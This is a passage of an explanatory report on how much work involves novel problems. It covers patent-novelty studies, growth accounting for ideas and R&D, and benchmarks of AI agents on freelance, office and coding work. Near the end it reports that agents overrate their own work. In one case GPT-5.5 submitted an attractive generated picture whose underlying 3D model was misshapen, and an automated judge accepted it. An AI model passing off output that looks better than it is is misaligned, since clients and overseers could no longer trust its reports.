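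The 60% also depends on how detailed the codes are. *Inventing modern invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues) measured new combinations in US patents up to 2000 using the detailed codes and the broad classes. Depending on the year, very roughly 45% to 80% of combinations were new by the detailed codes, but only 4% to 10% were new by the broad classes. Most inventions that looked new by the detailed codes therefore combined fields that inventors had combined before.

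Hartog and colleagues also found a surge in new combinations between about 1920 and 1950, whereas Youn and colleagues found a constant rate over two centuries. The results may differ because Youn and colleagues compared running totals since 1790, which can hide a rise and fall that lasts a few decades.

### How far apart the combined technologies are

Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes come from one class, and broad otherwise. About 44% of patents with several codes have been narrow. The share was around half before 1930, dropped to about 30% in the decades after World War II, and has climbed back to about half since 1970.

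This measure is crude because a single code from another class is enough to make a combination count as broad. The patent for recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different sources, counts as broad even though 20 of its 24 codes come from the same class.

Kim, Cerigo and colleagues (2015), in *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, used a finer measure. For each pair of codes, they compared the number of patents that have both with the number expected by chance. If code A appears on *a* of *N* patents and code B on *b*, the expected number is *ab*/*N*. In their example, A appears on 20 of 41 patents and B on 16, so about 7.8 patents should have both, but only one does. This is 4.3 standard deviations below the expected number, so the pair is highly unusual. Pairs that occur more often than expected are conventional.

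By this measure, most new combinations consist largely of conventional pairs. Kim and colleagues also looked at which patents became "hits", the 5% most cited by later patents. Inventions with a conventional core and one unusual addition had the highest hit rate, at up to almost 9%, and those made up entirely of unusual pairs had the lowest. Citations measure influence rather than novelty, but the 60% of patents with new combinations evidently include many that added just one part to others that inventors had already combined.

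### Codes and the habits of the Patent Office

The shortage of new codes since 1870 is partly due to how the Patent Office keeps its records. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents that fit. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2017) gives the example of nanotechnology, which became a class in 2004 but whose earliest patent dates from 1975. A researcher using today's codes would therefore date the technology to 1975, almost 30 years before the office recognized it as a field.

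Lafond and Kim show how much retroactive revision can distort the history of the main classes. When they applied today's classes to old patents, most classes seemed to have appeared in the nineteenth century, with fewer and fewer since. But when they used the class lists from each period, the number of classes grew steadily, by about 2.4 a year. They did not study the detailed codes that Youn and colleagues counted, but examiners revise those retroactively too, so the slowdown in new codes is probably exaggerated.

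The office has also created classes for reasons unrelated to new technology. In 1868 it increased the number of classes from 22 to 36, partly to share the work fairly among examiners. Much later it split its organic chemistry class, partly because some sections had grown too large to search. Forty percent of the patents granted in 1976 are now in a different main class.

Inventions that share a patent code can also differ greatly. One subclass for dispensing liquids includes a water pistol and a holy-water dispenser, and the class "heat exchange" covers both beer and milk coolers. A modern cooling device can share a class with a nineteenth-century milk cooler even if it works on a different principle. The near-absence of new codes is therefore weak evidence that inventors have stopped producing new basic technologies.

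### Looking for new words

Researchers can also study the text of patents instead of the codes. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) argues that text is a better guide to novelty, because codes are too broad and because unusual pairs of codes mostly reflect work that crosses disciplines.

Arts, Hou and Gomez (2021), in *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies*, examined the titles, abstracts and claims (the part that defines what the patent protects) of 5.6 million US patents filed from 1980 to 2018. They removed common words and checked whether the remaining keywords, phrases and pairs of keywords had appeared in an earlier patent. The two words of a pair can be anywhere in the text.

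| What has to be new | Share of patents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pair of keywords | 80% | Arts and colleagues |
| The exact set of codes | 60% | Youn and colleagues |
| At least one two-word phrase | 43% | Arts and colleagues |
| At least one keyword | 10% | Arts and colleagues |

As with source code, larger units are more likely to be new. But the 80% mostly reflects small additions. The average patent has 61 keywords, which form 1,830 pairs, and in the median patent only 0.9% of the pairs are new.

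Arts and colleagues tested their measures on 259 patents linked to awards such as the Nobel Prize. They matched each one with a patent from the same year that used similar words, and tried to tell the two groups apart. They identified 73% of the award patents using new keyword pairs and 64% using new pairs of codes. Guessing would have identified about half, so both measures detect a real difference, but neither does so reliably. The two are also only weakly correlated.

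The description of an important invention may contain little that is new. One of the award patents, for example, covers the FinFET, a transistor that takes up less space on a chip than earlier designs. The word "finfet" first appeared in this patent and was reused in more than 3,000 later ones, but the patent's text as a whole was more similar to earlier patents than about 70% of patents are.

Kalyani's *The Creativity Decline* (2024) measures a patent's novelty as the share of its two-word technical phrases that appear in no patent from the previous five years. The St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* gives the example of "cloud computing", which first appeared in patents in 2007 and made patents more creative by this measure only in that year. In almost 5 million patents by US inventors, an average of 7.6% of technical phrases were new, or 47 out of 616.

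This share was fairly stable from 1930 to 1980 but fell by 47% between 1981 and 2015, while the rate of new code combinations stayed at about 60%. The two results are compatible, because inventors can combine technologies in new ways and still describe them in established terms. Part of the decline may come from the measure itself, because the number of patents per person doubled over the period and each new patent was compared with far more recent text. Kalyani offers another explanation, which is that the share of patents from first-time inventors fell from about 50% in 1980 to 27% in 2016. Inventors are about three times as likely to file a highly creative patent when they first enter as later in their careers.

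By contrast, the more recent *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that inventions have become less and less similar to one another. The study used language models to compare the claims of more than 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023. It also found that cases in which two inventors independently claimed the same invention became 98% rarer.

*Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that modern language models matched human judgments of similarity much better than older methods based on word frequency. However, dissimilar inventions are not necessarily novel. A hinge for a folding phone and a valve for a fish tank have little in common, but both could be routine designs.

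Other researchers study whether new work makes earlier work obsolete or builds on it. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found that papers, patents and other creative work have become less disruptive. In one study of patent text, average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Three of the list's five authors also wrote a well-known 2023 paper that reached the same conclusion, and the team found studies mainly by looking for ones that cited that paper or three similar ones. Disruption also differs from novelty, since a new kind of battery can solve a previously unsolved problem without making older batteries obsolete.

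The text measures support the code-based findings in one respect, since most of what a typical patent describes already existed. They do not settle whether inventions are becoming more or less novel.

### When recombination is novel

Inventors who combine existing technologies can still solve novel problems. The combination may not have worked without further problem solving, and neither codes nor keywords show whether it did. Youn and colleagues describe the incandescent light bulb as a combination of electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. An inventor could have known about all four without knowing which filament would glow for weeks instead of burning out in minutes.

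The hard part is knowing which combination works, as it is with the lines of a computer program. The 161,000 codes form about 700 trillion sets of three, and nearly all of them are useless. Youn and colleagues imagine, for example, a toothbrush that makes espresso. Inventors reuse combinations far more often than they would if they chose at random, presumably because they search close to what has worked before.

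If many new combinations were close to ready, some should be predictable. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues tested this in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026), using pairs of international patent codes that had never appeared on the same patent. They trained a language model to represent each code by the words inventors use around it, so two codes score as similar if patents describe them in similar terms. Pairs that first appeared together in 2023 already had unusually similar descriptions in 2006.

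Fenoaltea and colleagues then used patents from 2006 to 2010 to predict which pairs would combine in later years. Given one pair that went on to combine unusually often and one that did not, their model ranked the first higher about 94% of the time. But only one pair in 20,000 counted as a new combination, so on average about 1,300 wrong candidates would rank above each right one.

So new combinations are far from arbitrary, and a machine could greatly narrow the search for them. But predicting that two technologies will be combined is much easier than making them work together. Someone in the 1990s could have guessed that phones would have cameras without knowing how to fit a lens and sensor inside them.

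Some recombinations need very little insight. The welder's mirror joined a mirror to a face shield, and Altshuller thought finding it meant choosing among a few dozen possibilities. The recombinant DNA patent also joined existing techniques, but few people would call the two problems equally novel. Whether combining known parts counts as solving a novel problem depends mostly on how hard it was to find a combination that worked. The same question arises with AI proofs built from known methods.

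Refinements can also involve novel problems. If an engineer gets two materials to bond after years of failed attempts, the patent may receive the same codes as the work of the people who failed. So the 40% of patents that reuse a combination probably include some that solved novel problems, while many of the other 60% solved familiar ones.

### From inventions to ordinary work

We can't apply any of these shares to work in general. Patent examiners select for novelty, so patented inventions should be more novel on average than most of what people produce at work. Many of these inventions also come from a narrow group of people. In the 1940s, engineers made up 0.7% of the US labor force but 25% of inventors, according to Hartog and colleagues.

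Suppose that inventing takes up 1% of all working hours, which is only a guess, and that those hours are split among kinds of invention in the same proportions as patents. New combinations of codes would then account for 0.6% of working hours, and inventions at Altshuller's top two levels for about 0.04%. The second figure is somewhat below the 0.1% of labor time that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga assigned to discovery and creation, though neither estimate is precise.

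Patents also leave out a lot of novel work. A surgeon who improvises during an operation, a mathematician who proves a theorem and a firm that keeps its process secret may solve novel problems without patenting anything. Failed attempts are probably a bigger omission in hours. An inventor can spend ten years on a novel problem without solving it, and none of that time appears in the patent record. If the hardest problems produce the most failures, they take up a larger share of inventors' time than of their patents.

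## How much economic growth comes from new ideas

Solving novel problems could take up very few working hours and still account for much of economic growth, because any number of people can use the same solution. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but programmers only need to write the spreadsheet's code once. Estimates based on hours or tasks could therefore greatly understate how much novel work contributes to growth.

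Economists have tried to measure how much innovations add to productivity or to a firm's value. These studies estimate the return to all innovation, only some of which involves novel problems.

### Whose products improve

*How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) divides US productivity growth among three kinds of innovation. A firm can improve its own product, win customers with a better version of another firm's product (creative destruction), or introduce a new kind of product. No dataset lists everything that American firms sell, so the economists inferred each kind's share of growth from the employment records of private nonfarm businesses from 1983 to 2013.

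In the economists' model, a firm employs more people when it has more products or better ones, so each kind of innovation produces a different pattern in employment records. If all growth came from creative destruction, firms would gain and lose whole products, and many would grow or shrink abruptly. If it all came from firms improving their own products, most changes would be small and no firm would close. The records fall between these extremes, with about a third of job creation at firms that less than tripled in size over five years. The average firm stayed about the same size, so they used growth in total employment to estimate how many new kinds of product appeared.

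They then looked for the rates of innovation that best reproduced these patterns. In the best fit for 1983 to 1993, firms improved 69% of their own products in each five-year period, and other firms improved the remaining 31%. The average improvement was 7.5%.

| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
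| Creative destruction | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New kinds of product | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Total productivity growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |

The study's categories depend on whose product loses customers, not on how hard the new one was to design, so they don't show that only 5% of recent growth came from novel work. In a presentation of the study, Garcia-Macia and colleagues list the Boeing 777 twice, as an improvement on Boeing's own 747 and as creative destruction of the Airbus A340, although Boeing's engineers solved the same problems in both cases.

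New kinds of product don't have to be novel either. In retail and services, the economists treat a new store as something like a new product, so another branch of a supermarket chain could count as one. The decline from 13% to 5% also mostly reflects slower employment growth, which fell from 2.4% a year to 0.5%.

Improving an existing product can require a lot of novel work. From 1971 to 2010, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Jones reports that by the end of this period, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Chipmakers would hardly have needed so much more research if known methods had been enough. When Intel replaced one of its processors with a denser one, it was improving its own product, but nobody had made transistors that small before. Other improvements copy what already exists, as when a hotel adopts the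 online check-in that its competitors already use. The 73% therefore includes both kinds of work, in unknown proportions.

The shares also depend on the data. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues used data from manufacturers to adjust the records to reflect changes in productivity, the share of growth from firms' own improvements in the last decade fell from 73% to 41%, and the share from creative destruction rose to 49%. When they used yearly changes in employment instead of five-year changes, the share from own improvements rose to 83%. The share from new kinds of product stayed at 10% or less in all these versions.

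The model attributes every change in a firm's size relative to its industry to innovation. A firm may shrink because its owner has died, but the model would count this as creative destruction. The model also assumes that firms' improvements to their own products are the same size, on average, as improvements made by rivals, so the estimated share of growth from each depends mainly on how often each occurs. If firms made many small improvements to their own products while rivals made a few large ones, the model would underestimate the rivals' contribution.

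### A few patents hold much of the value

Patents can show how unequal in value individual innovations are. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) estimated what 1.8 million patents were worth to the publicly traded US firms that owned them. The Patent Office issues patents on Tuesdays, so the economists measured how each firm's share price moved relative to the market from Tuesday to Thursday. Because share prices also move for many other reasons, they attributed only a small part of the movement to the patent.

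Suppose the method attributes 0.3% of a $1 billion firm's value, or $3 million, to news of a patent. Investors already thought the application had about a 56% chance of success, so the share price already included about 56% of the patent's value, and the $3 million is only the other 44%. The full value of the patent is therefore $3 million divided by 0.44, or about $6.8 million.

In 1982 dollars, the median patent was worth $3.2 million and the mean was $10.4 million. The top 5% were each worth more than $38 million, and the top 1% more than $121 million. These figures imply that the most valuable tenth of patents held at least 37% of the total value, while the bottom half held at most 9%.

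The true values are probably even more unequal. Simulations in *Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) show that the method gets the average right but makes values look more alike than they are. The method also divides value equally among all the patents a firm receives on the same day, even if one is a breakthrough and the rest are trivial.

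A patent's value to its owner is a poor measure of novelty. In 2001, Amazon received a patent for using the contents of online shopping carts to recommend other products, and its shares rose 34% in two days. The patent was valuable because it covered a way of selling more to each customer, whether or not the problem was hard to solve. Some of a patent's value comes at the expense of other firms. Kogan and colleagues found that firms grew faster after producing more valuable patents, but grew more slowly when their competitors produced them. The sum of all patent values includes these transfers between firms and leaves out what customers and imitators gain.

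### Breakthroughs and later productivity

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) identifies important patents by their text instead of their price. Important patents are those that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones. A patent's score is its total similarity to patents from the next ten years, divided by its total similarity to patents from the previous five. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which became common in later patents.

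The economists classed the top 10% of patents as breakthroughs. To check their method, they collected about 250 patents famous for their historical importance. On average, these ranked higher than 74% of all patents, though the method put pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

Productivity grew faster after periods with more breakthroughs per person. An increase of one standard deviation in this number predicted the following differences.

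| Data | Extra growth per year | Period after the breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, after World War II | 0.5 percentage points in total factor productivity | Up to 10 years |
| Whole economy, 1889–1957 | 1.5 to 2 percentage points in output per hour | Up to 10 years |
| Individual industries, since 1987 | 1 percentage point in productivity | 5 years |

An extra 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for ten years would leave productivity about 5% higher. In their analysis of the whole economy, Kelly and colleagues controlled for the total number of patents, so the result doesn't just show that more patenting precedes faster growth. But a patent counts as a breakthrough only if later patents resemble it. If an industry prospers for some other reason and its firms file many patents similar to earlier ones, the earlier patents will look more important and productivity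 will also rise. The results are therefore only moderate evidence that breakthroughs cause growth.

Breakthroughs do not seem to be worth much more to their owners than other patents. A patent at the 90th percentile of importance had an estimated market value only 0.23% to 0.47% higher than one at the median, or about $7,000 to $15,000 more for a typical patent. If that is right, firms have little financial reason to prefer novel work, even when it helps the economy.

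However, this comparison uses Kogan and colleagues' values for patents that the same firm received in the same year. Their method assumes that the values of all such patents come from a single distribution, and Arora and colleagues argue that differences between the estimates within that group are therefore mostly noise. When Arora and colleagues allowed patents that cite scientific papers to have a separate distribution, they found that these patents were worth more on average. They may be worth more because the inventions are better or because the patents are harder for competitors to get around.

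### Research or broad automation

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett say they expect AI to create more value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than by doing research. They dispute a conclusion we might draw if new ideas drive growth, that most of AI's economic value will come from research.

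Erdil and Barnett begin with official US statistics for 1988 to 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year, of which total factor productivity contributed about 0.8 percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 of those points to research and development (R&D) paid for by private firms. For public R&D, Erdil and Barnett use an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who credit it with about a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points. Private and public R&D together account for 0.4 points, which is half of the growth in total factor productivity but only about 20% of the growth in output per hour.

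About half of the growth in output per hour came from capital deepening, meaning workers had more equipment, buildings and software. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

A 1% increase in labor raises US output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably about five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. At these rates, doubling all labor would raise output by about 52% if nothing else changed, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. They acknowledge that R&D may have benefits that the official figures miss. But even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, they estimate that a 1% increase in it would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of labor.

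If AI labor is scarce, research may be the better use of it. The economy spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, so doubling all labor would take far more AI than doubling research labor. Doubling research labor has a fifth of the effect for a twentieth of the labor cost, which implies that a dollar's worth of AI labor would add about four times as much output in research as elsewhere. This ratio is rough because research also needs laboratories and equipment and may take years to raise output. But it suggests that Erdil and Barnett's conclusion depends on AI being cheap enough to use almost everywhere. They also point out that firms capture only part of the benefit of their research, so firms might use AI for ordinary work even where research would do more for the economy.

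Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job. They examined 14 tasks that the US government's occupational database lists for medical scientists, and judged that just six require only abstract reasoning. The rest include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. This gives good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a medical laboratory by itself, but it applies much less to mathematics or software, where researchers do little physical work.

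### Ideas and long-run growth

Jones attributes a larger share of growth to ideas. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and Jones divides this growth among five sources.

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Can it continue indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, from a rising share of people doing research | 0.7 | No, because the share cannot exceed 100% |
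| Ideas, from a growing population | 0.3 | Yes, if the population keeps growing |
| More education | 0.5 | No, because people cannot study for ever longer |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 | No, because waste cannot fall below zero |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | No, because the share cannot exceed 100% |

Ideas account for half of the total, but Jones did not measure their contribution directly. Jones got the 1.0 points by subtracting the other sources, and the 0.3 points for better use of workers and capital are a rough estimate. To divide the 1.0 points between growth in the labor force and the rising share of people doing research, Jones assumed that a 1% increase in the number of researchers eventually raises income by a third of 1%. The labor force grew by about 1% a year, which accounts for roughly 0.3 points. Jones attributed the remaining 0.7 points to the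 rising share of people doing research.

In this model, only population growth can keep adding to growth forever. If the population grew by 1% a year and everything else leveled off, income per person would eventually grow by only about 0.33% a year. At that rate, income per person would take about 210 years to double, compared with 35 years at the historical rate. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) applies the same principle to the whole world, where long-run growth in living standards depends on how fast the number of people looking for new ideas increases.

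The number of researchers has to keep rising because each further improvement is harder to find. In the model, the productivity that comes from ideas, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *R*/*A*^β, where *R* is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the whole US economy. If productivity doubles, *A*³ becomes eight times as large, so it takes eight times as much research to keep productivity growing at the same rate. β is only about 0.2 for computer chips, and it is 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

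### Why the two estimates differ

Much of the gap between 20% and half comes from what each estimate counts. Erdil and Barnett count formal R&D. Jones's remainder can also include ideas from abroad or from running a business, and Jones thinks starting a new firm should arguably count as research. For example, a restaurant owner who finds a faster way to organize the kitchen contributes to growth through ideas without spending anything on R&D.

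The estimates also treat capital differently. Suppose an engineer designs a more efficient truck, and delivery companies buy more trucks as a result. The official statistics count the growth from the additional trucks as capital deepening. Jones measures capital relative to output, and so attributes that growth to the new design if capital and output grow at the same rate.

This difference is large. If labor's share of the effect on output is 0.6, capital's is about 0.4. Suppose R&D directly adds 0.4 points to growth and capital eventually keeps pace with output. The total contribution *g* then satisfies *g* = 0.4 + 0.4*g*, so *g* is about 0.67 points. Counted this way, R&D accounts for about 35% of growth in output per hour instead of 20%.

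Even with identical accounting, the two estimates would measure different things. Erdil and Barnett estimate how much R&D contributed to growth over 34 years, when Americans were also acquiring more capital. Jones asks which sources of growth could continue once the temporary ones run out. R&D can contribute modestly to growth over a few decades and still be essential to it in the long run.

Jones's history also does not refute Erdil and Barnett's forecast about AI. The share of Americans in work rose only from about 55% to 62% after 1950, but AI that could do most jobs might multiply the economy's effective workforce. Jones now also emphasizes the breadth of automation, arguing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks.

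New ideas affect the growth of output much more than its current level, and this distinction matters more than the exact percentages. If everyone stopped looking for new ideas tomorrow, this year's output would hardly change, and it might even rise slightly if researchers moved into ordinary production. But growth in income per person would eventually fall from 2% to 1% a year, judging by Jones's figures. Over 35 years, 1% growth raises income by about 42%, while 2% growth doubles it.

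That example overstates the contribution of novel work, because many of the ideas in Jones's accounting do not solve novel problems. Some are existing methods that spread to more firms, and others recombine known ideas, as a large share of patents do. An AI that could only recombine known ideas might therefore still speed up part of the growth that Jones attributes to ideas.

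## How AI agents perform on paid work

Since 2025, researchers have given real jobs to AI agents, systems that use software and carry out many steps on their own. The agents failed at a lot of ordinary work. Novelty may not explain these failures, because agents can also fail at familiar jobs that are long, lack context, involve awkward file formats or produce results that are hard to check. So even if most paid work is familiar, an AI that can only rework known methods may not be able to do most of it, and the share of work that is novel may be a poor guide to what AI can't do.

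Most of these tests use jobs that a person has already finished, because graders need something to compare with the AI's version. Some of the jobs may have been new to the person who did them, but none contains an unsolved problem. So when an agent fails at one of these jobs, it can't be because no solution exists.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 240 projects, most of which came from freelancers who had already completed them. To build the set, the researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They left out physical work, teamwork, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. They then paid 358 freelancers an average of $41 per project for examples of past work, including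 the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After several rounds of checks, the projects covered 23 categories. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. Nobody had modeled that exact ring before, but a jewelry designer would know how to do it. Other projects included a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan based on a scanned drawing. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, so most of these problems were probably familiar to them.

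Each agent received the brief and the input files. Three people then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as being at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed. The best of the first six agents, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects. Those projects were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the full set's $143,991, so Manus's rate was 1.2% when weighted by price.

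Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons from about 400 evaluations. One result could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

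These categories describe faults in the result, not their causes, so "poor quality" could include some cases where the agent met an unfamiliar problem. But novelty probably doesn't explain why an agent would deliver an empty file or eight seconds of video. The pattern of successes is also hard to explain by novelty. Agents matched or beat professionals at making sound effects for a retro video game and designing some logos and advertisements, which takes some originality, but failed to draw floor plans that matched the sketches they were given. They did best when the work was mainly text, code, images or sound, and worst when they had to see and operate what they had made, as in architecture and game development.

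By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best automation rate to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from a better setup. The newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticize their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. Even so, its version of the ring was not good enough for a client.

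The early results are therefore good evidence that an AI isn't guaranteed to be able to do work just because the work is familiar. The later results suggest that AI can become able to do much of this work fairly quickly.

### Office tasks with clear instructions

Agents did far better on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks that OpenAI created at about the same time. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, favoring mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

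| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, drawings, video, audio and web apps |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Score in 2026 | 83% (March) | 15.8% (midyear) |

The best model at GDPval's launch was Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI later reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Both scores are the share of tasks on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

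The gap between 47.6% and 2.5% probably has little to do with how familiar the work is, because both sets of tasks are work that experienced people already know how to do. File formats are a more likely cause. A language model can write a legal brief directly, but to make an animated advertisement it has to operate several programs and watch the result. The graders' standards may also have differed. A lawyer might prefer the AI's draft to a colleague's even if both need corrections, whereas the judges of the freelance projects asked whether a client would accept the work.

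When experts rejected the AI's work on GDPval, the most common reason was that it had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 followed them better than most models but lost more often on formatting. It did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions, leaving out details such as where to find certain data. This comes close to a controlled test, because removing the details made the context harder to work out without making the problem more novel.

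Brand and Burnham (2026) review both sets for Epoch AI in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. An accountant's task on GDPval begins after someone has decided what report to write and collected the files. In an ordinary week, the accountant also has to realize that the report is needed and find out which of three spreadsheets is current.

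Some evidence also suggests that AI's progress on text-based work has not stopped at a particular kind of task. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from US occupational data. They found that AI had mostly improved continuously across many tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. But they only studied tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, so they could have missed other kinds of tasks where progress has stopped.

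### Length

Long jobs give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its errors, it will complete a 20-step job correctly about 82% of the time, but a 200-step job only about 13% of the time. Such an agent would fail most 200-step jobs even if every step were familiar.

On the freelance projects, though, the Center for AI Safety found that the success rates of the models it tested stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person needed increased. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but AI still could not do it, while agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. The number of hours a person needs is therefore a poor measure of how many difficult steps an agent faces, at least when the projects are so different.

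Task length seems to matter more when the tasks are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. These tasks are part of current research, so they may not already have a finished solution, unlike those in the two benchmarks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished the tasks without human help.

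| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The longer tasks had lower success rates in both months, but they may also have been less familiar or less clearly specified. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the improvement over time may not come only from better agents. For example, if agents always complete 40% of easy tasks and 6% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn to delegate four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 33% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it is.

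Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that required writing code to serve finished models to users. Novelty could be part of the reason, since a new model may need serving code that nobody has written before, while training runs often go wrong in known ways. But serving code also has to be fast, fit into a large existing system and work under heavy use, while an agent watching a training run may only have to notice that a number looks wrong. We can't tell from the two percentages which of these differences matters most.

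Researchers' descriptions of the agents give better signs of a limit on novel work. According to an earlier OpenAI report, described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments. High-level planning was a small part of their work. In the November report, researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so this division of labor may not last.

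### The difficulty of checking

Many of the agents in the Remote Labor Index could not verify their own work well enough to correct it, and Mazeika and colleagues think this caused many of the failures. A person who makes a bad floor plan, by comparison, can usually see that a wall is in the wrong place. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Results improved when a second agent opened the files, took screenshots and sent the work back for revision.

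The Center also built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, but it accepted too many projects. The researchers had adjusted it so that its average score for earlier models matched the human average, yet it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work that agents do poorly.

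GDPval's automated grader did better, agreeing with experts only about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. This fits the large difference between the agents' scores on the two benchmarks, because an AI can read a report more easily than it can inspect a 3D model.

Ease of checking could also explain why AI can fail at a familiar design job and still produce new mathematics. OpenAI released formal versions of many of its AI's proofs in October 2026, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. If checking matters this much, AI may be better suited to a novel problem that is easy to check than to a familiar one that someone has to judge by eye.

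### Requirements that nobody writes down

Software can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether the person in charge of a project would merge an AI's change, meaning add it to the official version. They work for Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also listed blocking criteria, faults that would make them reject a change outright.

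A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how well it meets the other criteria, such as good tests and consistent style. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for a harder version with larger changes and more blocking criteria.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
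| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
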